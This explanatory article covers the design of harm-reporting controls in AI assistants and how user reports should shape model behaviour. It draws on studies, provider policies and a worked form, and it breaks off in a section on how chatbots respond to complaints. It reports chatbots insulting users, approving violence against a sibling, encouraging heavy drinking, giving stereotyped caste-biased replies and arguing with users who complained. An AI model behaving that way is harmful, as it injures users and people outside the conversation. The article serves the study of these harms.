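# Harm reporting inside AI conversations: how to design it and how user reports should change model behaviour

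## What a harm report is and where it can go

A harm report is a user's notice to the company behind an AI assistant that one of the assistant's replies was harmful. Users usually send it from inside the conversation by pressing a thumbs-down button or a "report" link beside the reply, and some add a short explanation. Social media companies built the first large harm reporting systems to deal with posts that people had written. With an assistant, the company's own model writes the text, and a user's report can change how that model later behaves towards that user or everyone.

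Dhiraj Singha was applying for postdoctoral fellowships in sociology in Bengaluru and asked ChatGPT to tidy the English of his application. The journalist Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that the chatbot did so but also changed his surname to "Sharma", which Indians associate with privileged high castes. "Singha" signals that someone is Dalit, from the castes at the bottom of the hierarchy. The application did not contain his surname; the model apparently guessed it from the "s" in his email address. Suppose Singha had then pressed the thumbs-down button and typed that the assistant had given him an upper-caste name.

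Singha flagged the output when he pressed the button. A flag is any deliberate act by which a user marks an AI output as harmful, with or without an explanation. Flags are one kind of user signal, which is anything a user does that carries information about an output. If Singha had only typed "that is not my name" into the chat, that would also have been a user signal. The flag becomes a report once it goes to the provider for a person or an automated system to review, and the words he typed are the user's account of harm. None of these is yet a ground-truth label, which is a judgement that engineers treat as the correct answer when they train or measure a model. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that a flag expresses how one user interpreted an output, and that it can be worth acting on even if other people would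 interpret the output differently.

### Five destinations

The nearest place Singha's flag can have an effect is his current conversation. The assistant can restore his name and check whether it changed anything else, without involving anyone outside the chat. If he has misread the reply, the result is one more revision of one letter, so his report alone is almost enough reason to act.

A human reviewer has a harder job. Triage sorts reports by urgency and kind, which determines how soon anyone looks at them, and a changed surname will not look urgent next to a threat of suicide. A reviewer who opens only the flagged reply sees a well-written application from somebody called Sharma. To recognise the harm, the reviewer also needs Singha's draft, the email address in it and some knowledge of what Indian surnames convey.

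A report can also help the provider measure how often a harm occurs. One report shows at most that the harm happened once. The reporting rate, the share of outputs of a given kind that users flag, is not a reliable measure of frequency because it varies between people and between harms. To measure frequency, the provider has to examine both flagged and unflagged conversations. According to MIT Technology Review en español's *ChatGPT discrimina por raza y género* (2025), OpenAI analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and found that the user's name led to a negative racial or gender stereotype in about one reply in 1,000, and in one in 100 in the worst case. A report like Singha's is a reason to look for caste stereotypes as well, and pointing out what else to look for may be the most useful thing a report can do for measurement.

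The report may also indirectly influence the training of the shared model that serves all users. The company has its model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. It uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning procedure shifts the assistant towards outputs that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Singha's complaint would enter this process,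 if at all, as one data point that slightly changes the scores, not as a rule written into the assistant, and those scores would then affect replies to other users.

Finally, the provider can personalise the assistant, which means changing its behaviour for one user based on what that user has said or done. For Singha, this could be as small as a stored instruction never to alter his name. A mistake would mostly affect him, but the stored instruction might reveal his caste, and personalisation can cause harms of its own.

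How much Singha's word should count therefore depends on where his report is going. His word can settle what happens in his chat and most of what happens in his settings, but not what the shared model does for everyone else, because other users would be affected by an error and had no say in it. The person pressing the button seldom knows which of these the report could change. Cha notes that AI systems are so opaque that users who document harms can be unsure whether their effort will prevent any later ones.

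### Why a chat is not a post

The report button comes from social media, and so do many of the expectations around it. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) traces why almost every site that hosts its users' content adopted one. One reason was scale. People were uploading more than 100 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and flags let viewers help regulate it as volunteers. Flags also let a company present a contested removal as the wish of its community. American law gave sites little incentive to look for offending content before somebody complained, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms that take no part in creating such content, and copyright law protects those that do not know of an infringement. Sometimes sites added flags after public anger. Twitter introduced one for individual tweets in 2013, after Caroline Criado-Perez, who had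 campaigned for a woman on British banknotes, received a great many rape threats and more than 120,000 people signed a petition.

Crawford and Gillespie call the flag a thin form of communication. It registers an objection but gives users little room to express how strong the objection is or the reasons for it, and no site offered a flag for material that is troubling but worth keeping. The companies treated flags as evidence to weigh, even when thousands of people could see the same item. Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing in the soap opera *EastEnders* after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, but later restored it and apologised. YouTube kept the heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during the protests of 2009, because its staff judged it newsworthy.

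A report made in a chat comes with less information for judging it than a flag on a social media post. The standard remedies for a flagged post depend on its having an author and an audience. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of how social media users understand flagging, names removing posts and banning accounts. Removing the reply Singha received would protect nobody, since he was its only reader, and there is no account to ban because the company's own model wrote it. The company's legal position also looks different, since it cannot easily claim that it took no part in creating its model's words.

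A chat reply has only one reader, which also limits the evidence a report provides. If ten thousand people watch a video and forty flag it, the site can at least compare the two numbers. A chat reply gets one flag or none, and no one else saw it to confirm or dispute the complaint. To find a pattern, the provider has to decide which replies to different people share a fault, and that decision is already an interpretation.

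A reviewer may also be unable to reproduce the reply. Assistants choose their words partly at random, and Cha adds that the output can depend on a user's earlier behaviour, past conversations and even attributes the system has inferred. If a reviewer enters Singha's prompt in a fresh session and gets his correct surname, that does not disprove his account. Context within the conversation can matter just as much. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that answers "I agree with you!", which is harmless on its own but harmful after a hateful remark. A report that includes only the flagged sentence can therefore omit what made it harmful.

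### What users describe as harm

Two large studies of Reddit posts give some idea of what users would report through such a button. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika, an app that offers a simulated friend or romantic partner. 10,149 users had posted these excerpts, mostly as screenshots, between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand, and the language model GPT-4o labelled the rest. In total, 10,371 excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, in six categories.

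| Category | Share of harmful instances | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
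| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drug use (4.5%) or of self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Breaching privacy, or implying that the chatbot watches the user |

These are shares of what people chose to post, so they don't measure how often Replika misbehaved in ordinary use, and they describe a product of several years ago. The labelling also adds some doubt, because human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (22.7 per cent), compared with 29.3 per cent for the whole collection, which suggests that GPT-4o applied the label more freely. The categories are more reliable than the percentages. The second row is surprising because a general list of AI harms would be unlikely to include the experience of a user who wrote that their daughter was being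 bullied and got a remark about it being Monday.

Zhang and colleagues also sort the chatbot's role in a harmful exchange by who started the harm and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a perpetrator when it starts the harm and carries it out, as when it told a user "You're a failure". It is an instigator when it brings up something harmful, such as drug use, and leaves the user to act on it. If the user starts the harm, the chatbot is a facilitator when it takes part or helps, as when Replika offered to assist a user who wanted to drink heavily. It is an enabler when it approves, jokes along or fails to object.

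The AI's role in a harm affects whether users complain. Users have good reason to report an insult, but less reason to report an enabler, which gives them what they seemed to want. When one user joked about plunging head first into a barrel of nuclear waste, Replika joked back, and the user said it was the best thing Replika had said. The researchers counted the exchange as harmful. They call harm "actual" when the user reports it or reacts with sadness, anger or fear, and "potential" when nobody objects but the behaviour could still do damage. A reporting system will mostly collect cases of "actual" harm.

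General-purpose assistants draw a different mix of complaints. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments from November 2022 to June 2025 about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They used a language model to sort the risks users mentioned into the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's seven headings for trustworthy AI. Validity and reliability, which covers invented facts, inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests, accounted for 58.4 per cent. The rest were accountability and transparency (16.4 per cent), security and resilience (9.3), safety (6.4), fairness (4.5), privacy (3.9) and explainability (1.2).

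Most user complaints, then, are about a product that does not work, and a team that opens a channel for harm reports should expect plenty of these. Safety and fairness together account for about 11 per cent of complaints. The model that sorted the complaints agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of a test sample of 200 entries, which is accurate enough for the large categories but leaves the small ones uncertain. ChatGPT drew more complaints about safety and fairness than expected by chance, while Claude drew fewer about fairness and more about unstable service.

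The small headings contain some of the most personal accounts. A ChatGPT user with cancer described a reply hinting that a better diet and more exercise might have prevented the illness. The user had heard the same from people before, and it hurt. Many readers would take the reply for ordinary health advice, and a reviewer could not have learned from the text alone that it hurt this user, or why.

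### Harms that the user cannot see

Cha uses the term "experiential harm" for harm that people can recognise themselves and report as a bad experience. The cancer patient's hurt and Singha's surprise at his new surname are both examples. A button can collect reports of only this kind of harm, and it misses many cases because many people who notice a harm never press it.

A convincing falsehood does harm because the user doesn't notice it. When one Replika user didn't know whether the French Open was tennis or golf, the chatbot answered golf. Dinan and colleagues reproduce a more serious case from earlier research, in which a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers who recorded the exchange listed the potential harm as death, but the user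 had no complaint. Users with expertise can catch more of these errors. Li and colleagues quote a Reddit user who caught ChatGPT recommending that they switch off a browser security protection across a whole website. A beginner would probably have followed the advice and perhaps thanked ChatGPT for it.

Other harms are visible only when replies are compared. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes two of Google Gemini's replies about a successful Indian entrepreneur. When she was named Sunita Kamble, Gemini made her a Dalit founder of a sustainable packaging firm that created openings for marginalised women. When her surname was Sharma, she ran a venture-backed health-technology company and had appeared on several "30 Under 30" lists. Both descriptions are flattering, so a woman called Kamble who saw only the first would find nothing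 to report, because the stereotype is in the difference between them.

User reports also miss harm to people outside the conversation. One user asked Replika whether it was all right to hit a brother with a belt, and the chatbot replied that it was fine with that. The user got the answer they wanted and had no reason to report it, and the brother was not there to do so. A provider will find cases like this only by examining chats that nobody has flagged.

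## Designing the control that users press

When users notice a harm, the provider learns of it only if they find a way to report it. The design of the icon under the reply, and of any form it opens, affects who reports, what they report and how much a reviewer can learn from the report.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, found little research on how to design feedback controls and carried out three studies with the online marketplace eBay. They first inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, around March 2025. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated the feedback controls of three products from a set of twelve. The 11 criteria included how easy the control was to find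 and how clear its wording was. Finally, the researchers interviewed 13 people who buy or sell on eBay. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined one of ten problems with it, such as a biased or offensive reply, and showed on a clickable prototype how they would tell the company, while thinking aloud.

Interviews like these are good for finding ways people misread a control, but thirteen people are too few to show how common each misreading is. The interviewees were all US eBay users aged 36 to 70, and the problems they reported were hypothetical. A person who has just read a reply encouraging suicide may behave differently from one imagining a misleading product description. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and all 24 evaluators, and reviewed the manuscript, although the outside researchers ran and analysed the interviews.

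### Finding the control

Many products hide the control. On some, it appears only when the user moves the mouse over the reply or, on a phone, presses and holds it. Others put it in a menu, and a few offer it on their website but not in their mobile version. Hiding the control reduces the number of reports. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of ChatGPT users in which 78 people who had never used the feedback features were asked why. The most common reason, given by 35 per cent, was that they did not know the option existed. When the prototype had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons directly below the reply, all the interviewees noticed them, though some were unsure what they were for. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend icons that are always visible below the reply, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, from its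 HAX guidance for designers of AI products, also recommends a control at each item of output. The main drawback is clutter, and some of the eBay evaluators worried about the space a label would take.

A thumbs-down takes one tap and almost everyone recognises it, but it also looks like a vote. Some interviewees who had a problem they considered serious, such as a potentially harmful reply, ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a reporting option or a link to customer support. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself, which is a separate design problem. A thumbs-down without a comment is also hard for the provider to interpret. If Singha had sent one, a reviewer would probably have read it as another complaint about an unreliable answer.

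A separate flag lets users report harm specifically, but when the researchers placed one beside the thumbs, some interviewees could not tell how it differed from the thumbs-down. With a five-star scale, people were unsure what they were rating and found five levels too many. A plain text link was easier to miss and did not allow a quick vote. The researchers settled on thumbs for every kind of feedback, plus a "Report a problem" item with a flag icon in the menu for people who think a thumb is not serious enough.

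That arrangement fits what the interviewees did, but it makes the route for reporting serious harm less visible than the other. Providers can reduce the risk that users miss it by opening the same form from both places. A tooltip on the thumb that reads "Dislike" or "Not helpful" may lead users to think only about taste or usefulness, even when the reply was both useful and insulting.

### Naming the harm

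After the user presses the icon, many products show a list of preset categories. Choosing one is quick and lets the provider sort reports before anyone reads them. The list also shows users what kinds of complaint the provider wants. All the lists that Frik and colleagues examined covered the quality of the answer, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put it in a submenu. A user who sees "inaccurate" and "too long" but nothing about harm may reasonably conclude that the form isn't meant for reporting harm.

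The wording caused more trouble than the length of the list, because the labels required users to classify a problem when they could only describe what they had experienced. Interviewees understood "unsafe" mainly as physical danger and did not think of harassment or bullying. Some could not see how "Stereotyping or bias" might apply to an eBay feature, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Interviewees also doubted that they or other users could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law.

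The researchers responded by merging categories. They recommend "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". The word "potential" signals that users don't need legal expertise. They also suggest replacing "bias" with plainer words such as "unfair", "one-sided" or "shows prejudice", which isn't entirely consistent with their first label. Broad categories may be enough for a marketplace, but on a general assistant "Inappropriate or harmful" would cover both a coarse joke and encouragement to commit suicide, and whoever triages the reports would have to separate them. Narrow categories can still use ordinary words. For example, Bodyswaps' *Report a Response in AI Roleplay*, a help page for a product in which users practise conversations with AI characters, lists "Dangerous advice", "Sexual content" and "Offensive content".

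The researchers recommend a list of six to eight short options, with "Other" at the end and an instruction to choose all that apply. The instruction is necessary because most interviewees either assumed they could pick only one option or were not sure. The researchers also advise teams to move the most-used options to the top, but this is risky for harm reports because the most serious harms are rare and would end up at the bottom. Their template allows ordering by severity instead, and they tell teams to keep the harm categories even if few people choose them.

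Some users will choose a harm category because of their own prejudice. Microsoft gives the example of people who find images of same-sex couples offensive, as did the Facebook users who flagged the *EastEnders* kiss. Microsoft advises providers to write a policy for acting on flags that considers local norms without reinforcing prejudice. A reviewer can't tell from a tick beside "Offensive" whether the user is objecting to prejudice or expressing it, so the reviewer needs to see the conversation and preferably an explanation from the user.

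### The user's own words

Only the form's text box lets users describe a harm in full. The cancer patient could have ticked a category, but would have needed a sentence or two to explain to a reviewer why a remark about diet and exercise hurt. Comments take effort to write, though, and someone has to read them. Microsoft recommends setting up a process for interpreting them and considering whether to handle those about inappropriate outputs first.

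Cooper and Zafiroglu found that far more ChatGPT users had tapped a feedback button than had written a comment. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 users, recruited through social media, forums for ChatGPT users and developers, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the respondents, 76 per cent had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63 per cent had rated a regenerated reply against the original, and 29 per cent had written a comment.

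These percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general, because more than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 41 per cent had already used AI or data science tools beyond basic exploration, and the Prolific recruits had first answered screening questions about whether they gave feedback. The gap between tapping and writing is more informative because both figures come from the same group of people. Respondents with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write, although the association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). A provider that relies on comments may therefore learn most about harm from its more technical users.

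The 152 people who had written comments most often said they wrote their latest one to contribute to AI development. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common reason on the list. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the interface, which they think steers users towards complaints about performance. Their survey cannot establish that, because all the respondents used the same interface. The comment window even had a checkbox for harmful replies at the time. Perhaps people wrote mostly about performance because most of the problems they had were with performance, as the later complaints on Reddit suggest.

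The label and size of the text box affect what people write in it. Some of the eBay interviewees read the label "Do you have any other feedback?" as an invitation to raise a different problem rather than explain the one they had just selected. Frik and colleagues propose replacing it with "Do you have any additional comments?", which could easily cause the same misunderstanding. For a report of harm, "What happened?" seems clearer, though Frik and colleagues did not test it. A box two or three lines high also made some people think the company wanted a short answer.

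Several interviewees thought eBay should make at least the categories compulsory, since a form with no required fields seemed of little use to the company. The researchers disagree, because users who believe they must explain themselves may leave without sending even the thumbs-down. Serious harm is another reason to keep the explanation optional, because someone who has just had a distressing exchange should not have to describe it to report it.

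### What goes with the report

A thumb icon under a reply does not make clear what the user is reporting. Even when a simple feature produced only one item, interviewees disagreed about whether the thumb referred to that item or to the whole feature. A single reply is the right unit when an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. But if a chatbot has spent weeks discouraging a user from seeing friends, no single reply represents the harm, and few products had a control for the entire chat. Highlighting the sentence with the dangerous dose would save the reviewer a search, but highlighting can also remove the context that made a sentence harmful, and selecting text on a phone is fiddly. The eBay study did not test highlighting. A sensible default is to report the whole reply, with options to report a passage or the full conversation instead.

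The reviewer needs to see more than the flagged reply to judge a complaint like Singha's. Sending the entire conversation is best for the reviewer and easiest for the user, but it also shares everything else in the chat, which may include a diagnosis, a quarrel with an employer or messages from a friend who doesn't know about the report.

Most interviewees in the Frik study thought that a record of the session would help the company solve the problem, and many already expected the company to receive the exchange that led to the complaint. Only two mentioned that it might also collect data they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy that the record had no clear starting point. Screenshots would let users control exactly what they share, but many said they probably would not bother to take one. The researchers advise against asking for screenshots unless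 the other material is insufficient.

Most products did not indicate who would see the feedback, what data would go with it, or whether it would change the model for everyone or only for the person complaining. Any notice usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and by then some products had already sent the vote. The researchers recommend a short notice beside the "Submit" button, linked to a page specifically about feedback.

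In their own test, interviewees found the notice clear, but some said they would be unlikely to read it in real life. If users don't read it, it is hard to say they have meaningfully consented to sharing a transcript that records someone's suicidal thoughts. A better form would show users the messages it is about to send and let them remove some. Reviewers should see a mark wherever the user has removed something, so that they don't mistake an edited transcript for the full conversation.

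The control should also ask for permission to review a conversation separately from permission to train on it. A user who reports harm evidently wants someone to look at what happened, but may not want the conversation in a training set. Requiring users to allow training in order to report would discourage those whose conversations are most sensitive. If the provider offers the choice, it will collect less training data, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

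eBay's prototype included a switch that withheld the user's identity, and interviewees disagreed about it. Some saw the benefit, a few doubted that it would work, and others preferred to be identifiable so that the company could ask them questions. Complaints about shopping are seldom embarrassing, so these reactions are weak evidence of what someone reporting a sexual conversation with a companion app would want. The researchers encourage other teams to test the option. Law Cyborg's *How to Report an Incorrect or Unhelpful Answer*, written for users of a small legal assistant, explains clearly that users can choose whether to report anonymously and that staff can see only the reported conversation, not the rest of their chat history.

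### Sending a report and taking it back

Some products sent the report as soon as the user selected a category, which surprised the evaluators. Others gave no sign that the report had arrived. All the interviewees understood a filled-in thumb to mean that the company had received their feedback, and most also liked a short thank-you message. Frik and colleagues recommend using both, and warn companies not to promise a personal reply.

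Their prototype also had an "Unsend" link, which disappeared after six seconds. Many interviewees overlooked it until somebody pointed it out, but several could imagine wanting it, including one who mentioned sending something "in the heat of the moment". The researchers recommend an unsend window of five to ten seconds. They also recommend disabling the thumbs once the user sends feedback, because people were confused about what a second press would do.

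This solves the problem of accidental taps, but it doesn't address a criticism that Cooper and Zafiroglu make of ChatGPT's interface. They analysed the interface using Jenny Davis's framework, which classifies designs by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They concluded that the interface encouraged quick individual ratings, discouraged group feedback and discussion between users, and refused any changes to feedback after it was sent.

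Users need to be able to change a harm report later more than they need to change ordinary quality feedback. A user may learn from a doctor the next day that the assistant's advice was dangerous, or may regret sending a friend's messages. Six seconds is too short in either case. Providers can keep the thumbs buttons simple and still list past reports in the settings, where users can add to them or withdraw them. However, a provider that has detached a report from the user's account may no longer be able to find it, and one that has trained a model on it cannot easily undo the effect. The form should therefore state how long users have to withdraw a report.

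Groups are harder to accommodate. The stereotype in Gemini's two descriptions of an entrepreneur showed only when somebody compared them, so a form that accepts one conversation cannot capture it. Letting users attach a second conversation would help, but an organisation with several hundred such pairs would need a separate channel staffed by a person. Cooper and Zafiroglu call for lasting discussions between companies and affected groups about what language models are for, and they consider comments on individual outputs too narrow a form of participation. Their argument is about who has power over the technology, and a survey of individual users can give it only limited support. Such discussions also could not replace the button, because a group cannot raise a harm from a private chat unless it has heard about it.

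### The controls on offer in 2026

As of 21 July 2026, OpenAI told ChatGPT users to press the thumbs-down under a message, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern". The category is two taps away, and its name combines the two ideas that the eBay interviewees found hardest to apply. Singha might not have recognised a changed surname as a safety or legal concern. OpenAI has separate reporting routes for shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), and a general web form.

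OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* (1 September 2026) says people can report a shared conversation without signing in, so someone other than the original user can complain if that user has shared the chat. OpenAI's instructions don't specify how much of a conversation is sent with a thumbs-down. Its *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026) tells people who report a reply as unsafe for a teenager to include the prompt, the response and their reason. Users may reasonably wonder whether the transcript is sent automatically or they have to copy it.

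Google offers a "Bad response" button for Gemini, with "Offensive / Unsafe" among the optional reasons, and a separate "Report legal issue" item in the menu. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as of 15 April 2026, feedback includes the conversation and any personal content that Gemini has drawn from connected apps, while uploaded files are optional. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Users must sign in, and those with school accounts can rate a reply but cannot add an explanation, so a pupil can report harm through this control only with a thumbs-down. According to Google's instructions of 29 April 2026, when someone reports a reply from Gemini inside Google's office software, Google also receives the documents and emails that Gemini used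 as context, and other people may have written those emails.

Anthropic's usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' third-party copy, *Anthropic Usage Policy*, directs Claude users to a "report issues" thumbs-down button or an email address if they think an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as of 28 June 2026, when a consumer user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Unlike Google, Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, from 28 August 2026, describes the same storage for business customers. These organisations can switch the feedback control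 off, but their employees would then need another way to report.

CHAI, an app for chatting with AI characters, is closer to social media because other users create the characters. In its *Urgent Help and Support Services*, as of 18 June 2026, CHAI tells users that they can report any character or message inside the app and that the character's creator will not know who reported it. Users can therefore report a whole character, which suits harms that build up over many messages. They can also block characters and hide explicit messages, so they get some relief without waiting for a reviewer.

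Outside these four products, Mistral AI's reporting form leaves much of the work to the user. *How can I report harmful or illegal content* describes how the user selects a category, pastes in the full web address of the conversation and explains what it contains. Mistral requires the address to locate the content, but a button under the reply would supply that information automatically.

### A worked form

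The form below is for a general assistant. It follows the eBay recommendations where they fit and departs from them where a harm report needs more than ordinary feedback does. Pressing only the thumbs-down button records a rating and sends no text from the conversation.

| Part | Wording on the screen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | "Report harm", shown after a thumbs-down and also in the reply's menu with a flag icon | Some people take the thumb for a vote and look in the menu. Both routes open this form. |
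| Opening | "Tell us about a harmful reply. We do not read reports straight away. If someone is in danger now, contact emergency services." A link leads to local crisis lines. | A person in a crisis could mistake the form for a way to get immediate help. |
| Scope | "What is your report about?" This reply / Part of this reply / The whole conversation | "This reply" is already selected, so most people can skip the question, but slow-building harms have a place. |
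| Category | "What was wrong? Choose all that apply. (Optional)" Encouraged suicide or self-harm / Dangerous advice / Threatening or cruel / Unwanted sexual content / Unfair or prejudiced / False or misleading / Exposed private information / Something else | The labels describe what the user saw and need no legal or technical knowledge. Urgent harms come first, however rare they are. |
| Person affected | "Who did this harm, or who could it harm?" Me / Someone else / I'm not sure (Optional) | A person describing their own hurt gives the reviewer different evidence from a parent or friend who is worried. |
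| Account | "What happened, and why was it harmful? (Optional)" Under the question, in smaller type: "Tell us anything a reviewer might not know." The box is five lines high. | The question cannot pass for an invitation to raise some other problem, and the hint draws out knowledge that is missing from the transcript. |
| Transcript | "We will send the messages below. Remove any you do not want us to see." The conversation follows, with unticked boxes for files, content from connected apps and a second conversation. | The user sees the material before sharing it. Other people's documents stay out unless the user adds them. |
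| Review | "Our staff and automated systems will use what you send to review this report. We keep it for up to one year." A link leads to a page about reports. | The notice sits directly above the button, where it can still affect the decision. |
| Training | Unticked box: "You may also use this report to train AI models." | Refusing has no effect on the review. |
| Contact | Unticked box: "You may contact me with questions about this report." | A reviewer can clear up an ambiguous case, but only with the user's agreement. |
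| Buttons | "Send report" and "Cancel" | Nothing from the form leaves the device until the user presses "Send report". |
| Confirmation | "Thank you. We have your report. For 30 days you can read it, add to it or withdraw it under Settings, My reports." | The user knows that it arrived and has time to reconsider. |

The periods of one year and 30 days are placeholders for whatever periods a provider can honour. Frik and colleagues favour short forms on a single screen, and this form is longer than they would advise. A user in a hurry can ignore every question, glance at the transcript and press "Send report". If testing shows that the length puts people off, the question about who was affected is the easiest to drop, because a good account of what happened usually answers it.

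Singha might tick "Unfair or prejudiced" and write that the assistant had replaced his surname with one that signals a high caste. He would do well not to remove the message that contains his draft and email address. He might leave the training box unticked, because his explanation would reveal his caste more plainly than anything else in the chat.

Some faults in the form will show up in the provider's counts. If "Something else" becomes one of the most popular categories, the labels do not match what users experience. If many people leave at the transcript, they are probably unwilling to share so much, or the notice frightens them. If customer support receives many harm complaints but few come through the form, people probably cannot find the control or do not take it seriously. The counts miss people who give up without complaining anywhere. To learn about them, a team has to watch people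 try to report a problem on their own phones, preferably including some who have had a harmful reply and never reported it.

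## What the assistant should do when a user says a reply was harmful

Some of the eBay interviewees wanted to tell the chatbot itself what had gone wrong. In ordinary use, people seem to do this more often than they press a button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 199 typed complaints but only 65 presses of the dislike button. A report has to wait for a reviewer, but the assistant answers a typed complaint within seconds, and many users leave after reading that answer. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83 per cent of the conversations ended straight after a badly written reply to the complaint.

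Pressing the report button may not affect the conversation, because the flag goes to the provider and not the assistant. The interface can also pass the flag to the assistant and show a "Try a different answer" link. The link is better than an automatic new message, since some users will not want to hear more about the subject.

When a user does complain in the chat, the assistant should take these steps, most of which fit into one short reply:

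1. Recognise that the user is complaining about harm.
2. Stop the line of conversation that caused it.
3. Acknowledge the complaint without arguing.
4. Ask at most one question, which the user can ignore.
5. Offer a corrected reply.
6. Offer to send a report.
7. Direct the user to human help if anyone is in danger. Whenever this step applies, it comes first.

### Recognising a complaint

Harm complaints can look like several other kinds of message.

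| What the user types | What it probably is | What the assistant should do first |
|---|---|---|
| "My son read that and now he's scared to go to sleep." | A harm complaint, though nothing in it is hostile | Acknowledge the harm and correct the reply |
| "You useless piece of junk." | Anger, perhaps about a harm | Check the last reply for a fault, and ask what went wrong if there is no obvious one |
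| "No, the treaty was in 1987." | Disagreement about a fact | Check the fact |
| "Less cheerful, please." | A request for a different style | Change the style, with no apology |
| "That's so sexist!", about an old voting law | Criticism of the law, not of the assistant | Carry on with the conversation |
| "(OOC: please stop saying things like that.)" | A complaint from a user who has stepped out of a role-play ("out of character") | Drop the character and answer as the assistant |

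The assistant has to work out whether the user is objecting to something it wrote, whether they are describing an effect on a person, and what they want changed. It can't do this from the latest message alone. An angry message may also be a report of harm, because people who have suffered harm are often angry.

Insults and swear words are a poor guide. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a public site where people compare chatbots. One detector was a list of phrase patterns for insults, threats and attempts to force a model past its rules. The other used the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier. The phrase list flagged 31,755 user messages and the classifier flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages appeared in both sets.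 Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 means the detectors agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they agree perfectly.

The overlap was small because the detectors measured different things. The classifier picked up toxic content wherever it occurred, including requests for racist jokes. In a sample of messages that only the classifier flagged, 8.1 per cent were aimed at the assistant. The phrase list was also often wrong. When an AI judge checked a sample of its matches, it confirmed 30 per cent of the "insults" and 11.5 per cent of the "profanity".

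Neither detector looks for harm complaints, and both would probably miss the message about the frightened son. A team therefore needs to test its own detector on real complaints, including polite ones, and read some of the messages that the detector did not flag. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 that the detectors should have caught.

If a detector misses a complaint, the assistant carries on as before with a user who has been harmed. A false alarm does less harm, provided the assistant's response is modest. If the user only wanted a shorter answer, one sentence of acknowledgement does little damage, but a long apology and a crisis line would be absurd.

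### Acknowledging harm without giving way

Early chatbots often argued with people who complained. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) collected dialogues to train them not to. The researchers started with 7,049 excerpts from conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each excerpt was four messages long and ended with a message that workers had labelled "not OK". New workers wrote a reply telling the speaker that the message was not OK, and others then wrote a polite answer that accepted the criticism. After a further check, the researchers kept 7,881 of the 11,246 answers.

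Existing models did badly when the researchers gave them complaints of this kind. A model trained on Reddit conversations attacked the user most often. Another had a safety filter that made it change the subject, in one case to the musician Drake, but raters still classed nearly 10 per cent of its replies as attacks. BST 2.7B apologised more than any other existing model, but only 19.2 per cent of the time. When a user called it sexist to say women belonged in the kitchen, BST 2.7B replied that it was "biological".

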